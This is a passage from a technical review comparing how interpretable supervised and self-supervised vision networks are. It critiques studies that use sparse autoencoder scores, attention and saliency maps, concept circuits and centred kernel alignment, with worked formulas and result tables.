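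The same two networks appear in all nine rows, so the rows are not independent tests. DINOv2's lead in AIS nearly disappears with the matching-pursuit SAE on ImageNet and Caltech. With medians in place of averages, the supervised ViT leads on ImageNet rather than Caltech.

The kind of SAE often affects AIS more than the choice of network does. On ImageNet, DINOv2's AIS ranges from 0.08 with the TopK SAE to 0.43 with the matching-pursuit SAE. On every dataset, SigLIP has the highest AIS of the three networks with the vanilla SAE and the lowest with the matching-pursuit SAE.

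The networks differ in more than their use of labels. The DINOv2 model has 384 dimensions and the supervised ViT has 768, so DINOv2 gets twice as many dictionary entries per dimension. For the supervised network, Chiaburu and colleagues cite only the 2021 paper that introduced the vision transformer and don't name a checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the network learned from ImageNet's 1,000 classes or from a larger set.

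They tested the AIS on people, but on a small scale. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers about two features, one for branches and one for water. Over 14 images, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model predicted the activations better than people did, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Both features came from DINOv2, so the study did not test whether people would rank the two networks as the AIS does. In the larger experiment by Colin and colleagues, people understood a supervised network's features better than DINOv2's.

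### Problems with the Monosemanticity Score

The supervised ViT's higher Monosemanticity Scores may have little to do with its features, because each network was scored with a different reference encoder. Chiaburu and colleagues used the supervised ViT as the reference for DINOv2, SigLIP for the supervised ViT, and DINOv2 for SigLIP. This choice can change the score a lot. When Pach and colleagues scored the units in CLIP's last layer, the average was about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the reference and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. These two encoders differ in the similarity they assign to unrelated photos.

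Like CLIP, SigLIP learned from captions, and it may also give unrelated photos fairly similar vectors. This similarity alone could have raised the supervised ViT's scores. SigLIP's own features, scored with DINOv2 as the reference, had the lowest scores of the three networks in every combination of SAE and dataset, as expected if this explanation is right.

The published formula also has a problem. It divides by the number of pairs, whereas a weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights. For example, in a set of 1,000 photos, a feature might have an activation of 1 on ten photos of beagles and 0 on the rest. If the beagle photos have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, the feature scores 0.00007. If the average similarity between all the photos is 0.1, a second feature with an activation of about 0.5 on almost every photo scores about 0.025. That is over 300 times as much,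 although the second feature gives almost no information about a photo. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 0.8 for the beagle feature and 0.1 for the other.

Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00 for SAE features. Their published formula could hardly produce such scores for features that rarely fire, so they probably did divide by the weights. Chiaburu and colleagues also give a formula without that division, and their results suggest they used it. For every network and dataset, their score is highest for the vanilla SAE, which has the most active entries, and lowest for the matching-pursuit SAE, which has the fewest. Pach and colleagues found the opposite, and their average score fell from 0.37 for SAEs with about one active entry per image to 0.07 for those with 50. Chiaburu and colleagues also found higher scores for single units than for SAE features in all four DINOv2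 layers they tested, whereas Pach and colleagues had found the reverse.

This explanation is an inference from the published formulas and numbers, and checking the code could show that it is wrong. But the explanation and the change of reference encoder together make the nine-out-of-nine result weak evidence that supervised training produces more focused features.

### What can raise or lower the AIS

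The AIS is more clearly linked to what people can say about a feature, but it depends on the captions. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the patches, the average AIS for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01. They instructed the captioning model to describe only texture, shapes and colours in a close-up. A feature for beagles would be harder to predict from such captions than one for water or leaves, because a patch of brown fur could belong to many animals. If the supervised ViT has more features for whole objects, the procedure would put it at a disadvantage. Chiaburu and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that captions discard visual information and that a low AIS need not mean that a feature is hard to interpret.

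The scores also depend on the language model used. With the same vanilla SAE on DINOv2, different versions of the Gemma language model gave average scores from 0.20 to 0.35. That range is wider than the gap between DINOv2 and the supervised ViT in eight of the nine rows. Using the same language model for both networks helps only if its weaknesses affect both equally.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of instability in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They worked with two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four automatic scores, one of which, called simulation, works like the AIS. They varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in every score than the kind of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random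 choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the kind of SAE for less than 7%.

They also measured how much of the variation reflects stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same features score high each time, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly noise. For simulation, the results were:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
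| Random choice of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Model writing the explanation | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |

When the examples were randomly chosen again, the ten best features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features varied less, but the average simulation score on Pythia still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four text collections.

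Chiaburu and colleagues compare averages over 200 features, so some of the noise in their scores should cancel out, but a bias that affects all features of one network would remain. Unlike van der Ben and colleagues, they found that the kind of SAE had a large effect, perhaps because their three kinds varied so much in sparsity.

### Untrained controls and annotated concepts

A score that measures what an SAE has learned should fall when the SAE has random weights. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran this check on SAEs for CLIP in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. The average Monosemanticity Score hardly changed when they replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one, or even with random activations. Pach and colleagues designed the score for single features, but Chiaburu and colleagues also averaged it.

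A different control would train the SAE on a network with random weights. If features from an untrained transformer scored as high as those from a trained one, the score would mostly reflect the images and the architecture, so it could not show what labels or a pretext task had added. Neither Klotz and colleagues nor Chiaburu and colleagues ran this control. A comparison of training objectives needs it for each architecture, because a difference between two networks' scores means little if the scores of their untrained versions differ by as much.

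Klotz and colleagues propose two scores that did fall in their check. The first compares SAE features with what people have marked in each photo, such as 312 attributes of birds in CUB. For a feature and an attribute, it uses

F1 = 2 · (photos with both) / (photos where the feature fires + photos with the attribute)

Suppose 120 photos show birds with a striped breast, and a feature fires on 100 photos, 60 of which show striped birds. Its F1 is 120/220, or 0.55. If a second feature fires on 40 of the remaining striped birds and nothing else, the two together have an F1 of 200/260, or 0.77. The method combines up to three features because an SAE may split one concept among several. It then subtracts the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary is more likely to match a concept by chance.

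The second score tests whether the matched features respond to the attribute itself or to something that tends to occur with it. An image editor changes one attribute, such as a solid breast to a striped one, and leaves the rest of the photo alone. The features for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off:

score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed one)

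If the "striped" features switch on in half the photos and the "solid" ones switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. Klotz and colleagues made 2,933 such pairs of bird photos. They also made 2,534 pairs from everyday scenes in the COCO collection, in which the editor removed an object.

They compared CLIP with DINOv2. On birds, single DINOv2 features matched the attributes poorly at every dictionary size, and combining features helped more than it did for CLIP. With combined features, DINOv2's best scores were slightly higher than CLIP's for two of the four kinds of SAE and lower for the other two. The two networks gave similar results on COCO. In the editing test, CLIP's scores often dropped sharply as the dictionary grew, while DINOv2's generally dropped less.

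Neither network was clearly easier to interpret on these measures, although DINOv2 seems to spread bird attributes over more features. This fits Fong and Vedaldi's finding that self-supervised networks gained more from combining units. However, the evidence about training is indirect, because Klotz and colleagues used a small DINOv2 and a large CLIP and did not include a supervised network.

For both bird attributes and everyday objects, linear probes on CLIP's original activations matched the human annotations far better than any of the SAEs did. A poor match between an SAE's features and the annotations may therefore mean only that the SAE did not isolate a concept, not that the network lacks it.

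### One dictionary for several networks

When each network has its own SAE, a feature in one network's dictionary has no fixed counterpart in another's. A shared dictionary would let researchers compare networks feature by feature. Pach and colleagues cite universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025, as a way to discover concepts that different image networks share.

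*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its shared dictionary from a language model's existing SAE, where the entries already had written labels. A linear layer turns each patch vector from an image network into an input for the language model. The researchers trained this layer so that the language model could answer questions about the image and the SAE could reconstruct the patch's activations. An entry labelled "cat" can then fire for an image patch.

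They used this to test whether concepts fire in the right place. For each image, they took the strongest entries whose labels named an object in the picture and checked whether the patch that activated each entry most was inside the box people had drawn around the object. With the language model Gemma-2-2B, the patch was inside the box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2 and 20.1% for CLIP. I-JEPA, a self-supervised network that learns by predicting the encodings of hidden image regions, reached 70.2%.

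Kravets and colleagues think DINOv2 keeps local detail because its training has to relate small parts of an image to the whole. They think CLIP can discard location because it only has to match a whole image with its caption. They did not test this explanation by changing the training objective of a single network. CLIP's low score also depends partly on the language model. With a larger one, CLIP's accuracy was noticeably higher, but still well below DINOv2's.

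Kravets and colleagues did not include a supervised classifier in this comparison, but their result suggests another reason for DINOv2's higher AIS. The AIS compares predicted and real activations square by square, so a network scores poorly if its features activate away from the things they represent. The Monosemanticity Score uses one activation per image and ignores location. DINOv2 also did better than a supervised network on the earlier test of whether two patches belong to the same object.

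### Concept circuits

An SAE describes one layer at a time, while a network's prediction depends on how features in many layers work together. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) traced these connections in CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but approximates a computation rather than reconstructing its own input. It models the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each patch separately:

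zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ)  
ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ zᵏ, summed over layers k = 1 to l

Here xˡ is the input to the MLP in layer l, zˡ holds the feature activations, φ keeps them sparse and ŷˡ approximates the MLP's output. Features in early layers can therefore contribute directly to later ones.

The connection from feature s to a later feature t is based on the dot product of the direction that s adds to the network's activations and the direction that t responds to. Both directions are learned weights, so the dot product is the same for every image. Two features can have a large dot product and almost never be active together, so Chen, Li and Peng multiply it by how often both are active. A dot product of 4 between features active together 1% of the time becomes 0.04, and a dot product of 1 between features active together 20% of the time becomes 0.2. The resulting graph of features and connections is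 the network's global concept circuit.

The two numbers sometimes disagree. In the supervised ViT, a feature for graffiti had a strong connection to the class "freight car" even though the two were rarely active together. This suggests that the network had learned to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car.

To test the circuits, the researchers chose 50 ImageNet classes and found the ten features with the strongest connections for each. They then fixed these features at their average activation, which removes the information they carry about a particular image. The table gives the average accuracy:

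| Network | Unchanged | Ten random features fixed | Ten strongest features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The strongest features matter in all three networks, but least in DINO. DINO may spread the evidence for a class over more features, which would make its predictions harder to trace to a few features. The transcoder may also fit DINO less well, because Chen, Li and Peng chose its sparsity and dictionary size on CLIP and reused them in the other experiments. They ran this test to validate the circuits and did not use it to compare kinds of training.

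In their own comparison, they added up the connections between each pair of layers. In CLIP, the connections were densest among the deep layers. In DINO, they were strongest between the shallow and middle layers, and in the supervised ViT they mostly linked neighbouring layers. The supervised ViT's circuit for the class "cat" already had a cat feature in layer 8.

Chen, Li and Peng use these patterns to explain what the networks do well. They argue that CLIP generalizes well because it relies on abstract concepts in deep layers, and that DINO is good at tasks such as outlining objects because it concentrates on colours and textures. They also argue that the supervised ViT develops its concepts gradually and can recognize easy classes before the last layer. They measured the layer patterns, but did not test these explanations by changing the connections between layers to see whether the abilities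 changed too.

DINO and the supervised ViT are more closely matched than most pairs in such comparisons, because both were trained on ImageNet photos, but this is only one network of each kind. The transcoder also models only the MLPs and reflects attention indirectly, so these circuits only partly show how information moves between patches.

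## Saliency and attention maps

To make a saliency map for a photo, researchers need a single number to explain. A classifier provides one, such as its score for "beagle". A self-supervised network outputs a vector of several hundred numbers. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that none of these numbers needs to correspond to anything a user could name.

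### Two ways to get a number

One solution is to train a linear probe on the frozen network and explain the probe's score for a class c:

y_c(x) = w_c·f(x) + b_c

Here f(x) is the network's vector for photo x, and w_c and b_c are the probe's weights and offset for that class. The map then shows which pixels count as evidence for "beagle".

Crabbé and van der Schaar's solution needs no labels. They explain a similarity:

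g(x̃) = f(x)·f(x̃)

The saliency method keeps the vector f(x) fixed and changes parts of x̃, which starts as the same photo. If the method's pixel scores add up to the output, they total ‖f(x)‖², the squared length of the vector, minus a constant.

Suppose a photo of a dog on a sofa produces the vector (3, 4), where the first number comes from the dog and the second from the sofa. The similarity starts at 25. Hiding the dog leaves (0, 4) and lowers the similarity to 16, while hiding the sofa leaves (3, 0) and lowers it to 9. The dog therefore accounts for 9 of the 25 and the sofa for 16. A probe for "dog" might ignore the sofa, so the similarity map and the probe's map can differ even though both are correct.

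Dot products don't change when all vectors rotate together, so this map works equally well in a layer whose individual units can't be interpreted. It also works on a supervised network whose final classifier has been removed, leaving it without named outputs too. The map cannot show which property makes a region bright.

Explaining one unit at a time is not an easy alternative. Crabbé and van der Schaar made maps for individual units in autoencoders trained to keep their units independent, but how readable the maps were seemed unrelated to how independent the units were.

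### How much the probe changes the map

A probe makes supervised and self-supervised networks comparable, but it also affects the explanation. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How to Probe*. They froze ResNet-50 networks trained with class labels, MoCo-v2, CLIP, or one of two self-distillation methods, BYOL and DINO, and trained new probes on each to classify ImageNet photos.

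Their main test arranges photos of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. For each class, the score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the correct photo:

score = (positive values in the correct cell) / (all positive values)

A completely even map scores 25%.

Gairola and colleagues compared two losses for the probe. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, depends only on differences between class scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can change the map. Suppose a photo activates a dog feature and a grass feature, both at 1, and the probe's weights on these features are (2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "car". Adding (0, 5) to both gives (2, 5) and (0, 5). "Dog" still leads by 2, but grass now contributes 5 of the 7 points for "dog". In one real example, two probes with identical predictions scored 65.7% and 11.9%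 on the grid test.

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so raising every score increases the loss for the wrong classes. The table shows grid scores for ordinary ResNet-50s. The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

| Backbone | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy | Gain |
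|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 9 | 32 | 23 |
| MoCo-v2 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 | 18 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 | 32 |

For ordinary ResNet-50s, these numbers don't support Gairola and colleagues' conclusion that the probe's training matters more than the pretraining method. Changing the loss moves the score by 18 to 40 points, while changing the backbone moves it by up to 43 points with cross-entropy and up to 60 with binary cross-entropy. All three self-supervised networks score higher than the supervised one, whichever loss either uses. The same holds for integrated gradients, a method that adds up the score's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a baseline image to the photo. With that method and binary cross-entropy, the supervised network scored 28 and the self-supervised ones scored between 69 and 83.

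The conclusion holds much better for B-cos networks. Their layers push the weights to align with the input, so the network's own computation can be used as a saliency map. In these networks, changing the loss raised the supervised network's score from 15 to 87, DINO's from 43 to 80, MoCo-v2's from 48 to 81 and BYOL's from 43 to 71. With the better loss, the supervised backbone scores highest, but only 16 points above BYOL, the lowest.

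Vision transformers show a third pattern. With a method that traces a prediction back through the attention layers, the supervised network rose from 34 to 50 on the grid, DINO from 31 to 43 and MoCo-v3 from 48 to 52. A second test measures how much of the map falls inside a box around the object. When the box covered less than a quarter of the image, the supervised network scored 28.2 with binary cross-entropy, MoCo-v3 scored 36.5 and DINO scored 41.7. The choice of loss changed these scores by about 2 points. But with CausalX, which measures how interventions affect the prediction, all three networks scored about 15. DINO's advantage on small objects may therefore depend on methods that use its attention.

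The type of probe also affects the quality of the maps. On the ordinary DINO network, replacing the linear probe with three B-cos layers raised the grid score for integrated gradients from 70 to 89 and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Three conventional layers also improved accuracy but often made the maps worse.

Both tests give higher scores to maps that stay on the object, but a faithful map doesn't always do that. A correct map of one of DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on the object, would score poorly on the box test.

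### Object outlines without labels

The best-known argument that self-supervised networks are easier to read comes from DINO's attention maps. A vision transformer processes one extra vector alongside the patches, called the class token even when training uses no classes. In each attention layer, this token produces a query q, and each patch i produces a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Leaving out scaling and the token's attention to itself, the result is

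aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)  
o = Σ aᵢvᵢ

The attention map shows the weights aᵢ. Each layer has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different learned weights.

Caron and colleagues turned the last layer's maps into outlines by keeping the patches with the most attention. They compared these with hand-drawn outlines in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photos, and reported the best head. All the networks were small vision transformers of the same design:

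| Training | Overlap with true outline (%) |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 |
| Supervised | 27.3 |
| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

The supervised network did little better than an untrained one. The advantage extends beyond self-distillation, since MoCo-v2 is contrastive and SwAV uses clustering. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of the training objective than most comparisons of well-known models, because the networks share an architecture and the trained ones all learned from ImageNet photos.

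It only covers the last layer, though. Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, measured every block of a base-sized DINO and three supervised transformers of the same size. They also tuned the supervised networks briefly to produce smoother patch vectors. The overlaps on PASCAL VOC were:

| Network | Last block | Best block | Last block after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 31.0 | 39.2 | – |
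| DeiT-III, supervised | 17.0 | 43.8 | 40.2 |
| DeiT-Distilled, supervised | 14.7 | 35.7 | 33.3 |
| FlexiViT, supervised | 21.7 | 41.1 | 37.6 |

Two of the three supervised networks outline objects better than DINO when each network uses its best block. They form good outlines near the middle of the network but lose them in later blocks. DINO still leads on a second test, which measures the share of attention inside ImageNet's object boxes. Its best block scored 82.9%, while the supervised networks' best blocks scored 73.8% to 78.2%.

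Wróbel and colleagues traced the loss to the MLPs, which in supervised networks add sharp differences between neighbouring patches that don't follow the edges of objects. The tuning penalizes them with

penalty = Σ max(0, μᵢ − μᵢ₋₁)

where μᵢ is the average spatial frequency of the main patterns in the patch vectors after block i. It is high when values change abruptly from patch to patch. Other terms preserve the orientation of the patterns and the network's original predictions. The tuning changed only the MLPs and the classifier, used about 83,000 images, and cost at most 0.4 points of ImageNet accuracy.

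The penalty encourages smoothness, so smoother maps were expected, but the maps also moved closer to object outlines, which the penalty doesn't contain. Training with labels therefore doesn't rule out object-shaped attention, although networks trained with ordinary supervision tend to lose it before the last layer. Even after tuning, all three networks were still worse than DINO at finding objects by grouping their patch vectors.

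### Artefacts in larger networks

DINO's clean maps are also unusual among self-supervised networks. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found bright spots on empty background in the attention maps of DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and the supervised DeiT-III. The patches at these spots have vectors about ten times as long as normal. In the largest DINOv2, such patches make up about 2% of the total.

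A linear probe identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from normal vectors but only 22.8% of the time from long ones. When a probe classified aircraft types from a single patch's vector, accuracy was 17.1% with a normal vector and 79.1% with a long one. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network discards the local content of uninformative patches and uses the space to store information about the whole image, so a bright spot on the sky in an attention map can carry information about the plane.

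In DINOv2, the artefacts appeared only after a third of training and only in the three largest of six sizes. Caron and colleagues' DINO networks were all smaller than those three, so their clean maps may be partly due to their size. Size doesn't fully explain the artefacts, though, because DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had them at the base size, where DINOv2 had none. Darcet and colleagues say the training method seems to matter, but they could not fully determine which aspects of it cause the artefacts.

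Their solution is to add registers, extra vectors that belong to no patch and that the network can use for storage. Networks trained with registers had no long patch vectors. Darcet and colleagues then ran LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches, and counted how often its box overlapped the true one by at least half. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the results were:

| Network | Without registers (%) | With registers (%) |
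|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, supervised | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

DINO reached 61.9% in earlier work. DINOv2 and DeiT-III were both trained on ImageNet-22k here, but DINOv2 was the larger network, so the gap between them could be due to size as well as the training objective.

Registers have since become easier to add. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds them at test time and suggests that they may mainly serve to hold large activations. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer, includes four registers by default. Its attention maps are clearer than DeiT-III's, mainly because of the registers and a different way of encoding position. Changing the architecture can thus make attention maps much easier to read without changing where the labels come from.

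A cleaner map can still mislead. With registers, the class token's output has two parts:

o = Σ aᵢvᵢ (patches) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (registers)

The usual attention map shows only the patches. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) removed one part of the output at a time in four sizes of DINOv2. The patches alone gave almost the same representation as the full output in the two smaller networks, but not in the two larger ones, where classifiers that relied on the patches did poorly. For one photo in the largest network, the part that came from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two were practically unrelated. Most of the information had come through the registers, which the map does not show.

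Removing the registers does not solve this, because the class token can carry information forward from earlier layers in the same way. Lappe and Giese studied only DINOv2, so their result does not show whether large supervised networks have the same problem.

### Meaning and position across layers

Attention maps show one image at a time. Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, used a method that shows what patches in different images have in common. They sorted patch vectors from many photos into 27 clusters and coloured each patch by its cluster. If one colour covers the dogs in every photo, the cluster reflects meaning. If it always covers the bottom-left corner, it reflects position. They measured the second effect with

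positional effect = I(position; cluster) / H(cluster)

The score is 0 if a patch's position gives no information about its cluster and 1 if it determines the cluster. Hand-drawn labels also score above 0, since sky is usually at the top of the image.

The study covered a supervised transformer, CLIP and eight self-supervised transformers: MAE, MoCo-v3, Mugs, iBOT, DINO, DINOv3, and DINOv2 with and without registers. In DINO, the keys reflected position in the second and third layers, but the effect faded in later layers. In MAE it emerged around the fifth layer, and in DINOv3 it was strong throughout. Position had much less effect on the patch vectors that each layer passes on, except in DINOv3's last layers. In the large DINOv3, patches along the top and bottom of photos fell into clusters matched to "ceiling" and "floor", whatever the photo showed.

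Networks and layers with stronger positional effects tended to match the labeled objects less well (correlation −0.59). The pretext task matters, since the networks trained with masking had the strongest positional effects in their keys.

Middle layers usually matched the labels best in both supervised and self-supervised networks. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the closest match for a point on one object, such as a horse's ear, is the same point on another object in a different photo. The supervised network and CLIP got much worse at this after their best layer, while most self-supervised networks declined only slightly. In the final layers of the supervised network and CLIP, a single point often matched large areas of the other photo, including background. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting one label or caption for the whole image favours a global summary over local detail.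 This fits Wróbel and colleagues' finding that supervised outlines deteriorate in late blocks.

The base-sized supervised network matched 31.0% of points at its best layer, compared with 35.5% for DINO and 57.9% for DINOv3. DINOv3's much larger training set may explain some of its lead, but DINO outperformed the supervised network despite training on ImageNet-1k, which is smaller than the ImageNet-21k dataset used for the supervised network.

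Comparisons of segmentation scores are sensitive to where the features are read and which labels are used. Reading DINOv3's last layer after its final normalization step instead of before it raised the score by more than 15 points, compared with about 2 to 3 points for the supervised network. A sensible grouping can also get a lower score if it doesn't match the labels. With 97 clusters, the base-sized DINOv2 with registers grouped animals by kind, such as cats and elephants, while the large version grouped faces, necks and legs across kinds. People can name both groupings, but a list of animal names would match only the base model's.

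### Why an outline does not identify a feature

In the attention formula, the weight aᵢ determines how much patch i contributes, and the value vᵢ determines what it contributes. An attention map shows only the weights. A patch on a brown dog in the middle of a photo may encode fur, brown, "animal", "foreground" and "centre of the image" all at once, so a network that uses only the colour can have the same attention map as one that uses only the animal.

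The location can also mislead, because earlier layers have already mixed information between patches. Darcet and colleagues' background patches are an extreme case. According to Wróbel and colleagues, *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) examines how this mixing makes background patches more likely to encode the meaning of objects.

A saliency map for a probe's score covers only one class, but the score for "beagle" can still depend on ears, coat or pose, which all lie inside the same outline. Comparing many photos helps, as it did with DINOv3's "floor" cluster, which looks like a floor detector in any photo that has a floor. When two properties nearly always occur together, researchers have to change one of them. If editing a dog's coat from brown to white makes the "beagle" score drop sharply, the network was relying on colour, even if the map outlines the dog perfectly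 in both versions.

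## Networks that differ only in training objective

To isolate the effect of labels, researchers have to change only the training objective and keep the data, size, architecture and training length the same. Few studies come close to this, and most of those measured what the networks represent rather than how hard those representations are to interpret.

### Parts and whole objects

*Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability* (You, 2021), an MIT thesis, compared a contrastive network with an equivalent supervised one. Under Network Dissection, units in the contrastive network tended to respond to parts of objects, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person, while those in the supervised network tended to respond to the whole dog or person. Saliency maps showed that the contrastive network relied on more specific parts of the image. Its representations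 were also less sparse.

Random cropping may explain the difference. A contrastive network often has to match crops that show different parts of a dog, so representing each part helps with the task. In supervised training, all these crops have the label "dog", and the network can treat them alike.

You's result is mainly about content. "The top half of a dog" is easy to understand, although no single word describes it. Counting detectors could miss the difference. In the earlier example with a 500-pixel mask, a unit that fires only on the top halves of dogs can reach the same maximum score for "dog", 0.125, as a unit that fires on whole dogs. Network Dissection would call both dog detectors, and only someone who looked at the images would notice the difference.

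The sparsity result is more relevant to how hard a network is to interpret, because if more units are active on each photo, an explanation of a single output has to cover more units. But none of You's three methods measures how well people understand the units.

### Captions, colours and textures

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images. Both networks used the ViT-B/16 architecture, the same learning rate and 20 epochs of training, but only CLIP received the captions. A linear probe for ImageNet classes reached 65.8% accuracy with CLIP and 66.4% with DINO. The public version of CLIP scores higher than that of DINO, 79.5% to 76.1%, but it was trained on 400 million images and DINO on 1.28 million.

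The two networks still organised images differently. Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one network and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a kind of object or some text, while those similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. This search picks out the largest differences between the networks, so the pairs it finds aren't typical.

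This difference in content does not make DINO harder to interpret, since people can name a colour as easily as an object. But the probes do measure one kind of difficulty, and on them CLIP did better than DINO by 20.6 percentage points for car models and 9.3 for bird species, while DINO did better by 2 points for flowers. The comparison can't show the effect of class labels, because neither network learned from them.

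A medical study, *Comparison of Supervised and Self-Supervised Deep Representations Trained on Histological Images* (2022), did include networks trained with labels. It examined networks trained for the Gleason score, which pathologists use to grade prostate cancer. Changes in contrast and texture affected the self-supervised networks more, while the supervised networks encoded more information about shape. Again, the networks differ in what they represent, which does not necessarily make either kind harder to interpret, because people can describe textures as well as shapes.

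### Centred kernel alignment

These studies each looked for particular properties, such as colour or object parts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares two whole layers, without a list of concepts. It tests whether photos that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

Researchers run the same photos through both networks and subtract each layer's average vector. K′ᵢⱼ is then the dot product of the vectors for photos i and j in the first network, and L′ᵢⱼ is the same quantity in the second. Over all pairs of photos,

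CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K′ᵢⱼ² · Σ L′ᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are the same up to scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Take four photos: a brown dog, a white dog, a brown car and a white car. Network P has a single unit, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cars. Network Q also has one unit, which is 1 for brown things and −1 for white ones. Network R has both units. The table gives the dot product for each kind of pair, where a photo paired with itself counts as sharing both properties:

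| Pair | Number of pairs | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object, same colour | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same object, different colour | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Different object, same colour | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Different object, different colour | 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

For P and Q, the products cancel out and CKA is 0. For P and R, the products add up to 16 and the squares to 16 and 32, so CKA is 16/√(16 · 32), or 0.71. Q and R also score 0.71. We can tell from this score that R shares something with each of the other networks, but not whether they share the object or the colour.

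Rotating R's two units by 45 degrees mixes object and colour in both of them but leaves the dot products unchanged, so CKA between R and its rotated copy is 1. Bau and colleagues' rotated AlexNet layer would also have a CKA of 1 with the original, even though it lost 80% of its distinct concepts. A high CKA can show that two layers encode similar information, but their units can still differ greatly in how readable they are.

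### Where supervised and contrastive networks diverge

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) uses CKA to compare SimCLR with supervised training. Both networks were ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Each block in a ResNet computes a change and adds it to a running total. The running totals in the two networks were similar through the early and middle layers, but the changes were similar only in the very first layers. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the networks arrive at similar representations in different ways.

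The running totals diverged quickly in the last of the four groups of blocks. To find out why, Grigg and colleagues made two altered copies of every test photo and measured how similarly each layer responded to them. SimCLR's layers became less sensitive to the alterations with depth, especially near the end, as its loss requires. The supervised network did not learn this insensitivity, although it was tested on weaker alterations, of the kind it had trained on. Grigg and colleagues also computed the CKA between each layer and the class labels. It rose with depth in both networks, but much faster in the last group of the supervised network.

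A probe for object class would not have revealed the divergence in the later layers, because its accuracy kept rising with depth in both networks. The two networks were also trained with different kinds of image distortion, so some of the divergence could come from the distortions rather than the labels.

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, removed that problem. They started several ResNet-50s from the same weights, gave them the same batches of photos with the same random alterations, and changed only the loss. The four losses used labels in different ways:

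- The contrastive loss used no labels.
- The negatives-only loss was contrastive but used labels to leave out comparisons between photos of the same class, so it no longer pushed two beagles apart.
- The supervised contrastive loss pulled all photos of a class together.
- Cross-entropy trained the network to predict the class, as in ordinary supervised training.

After 1,000 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CKA with the contrastive network was 0.87 for the negatives-only network and 0.043 for the supervised contrastive network. The ordinary classifier's similarity to the contrastive network dipped early in training and then rose, but stayed below the negatives-only network's.

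With 200 equally common classes, only about 0.5% of the other photos in a batch share a given photo's class, so the negatives-only loss differs very little from the contrastive loss. Luthra and colleagues proved that the two networks' similarity patterns stay close during training, with a stronger guarantee for more classes. The guarantee is too loose to be useful beyond the first few epochs of large-scale training, but their experiments also showed higher similarity with more classes. Similarity fell when training continued for much longer.

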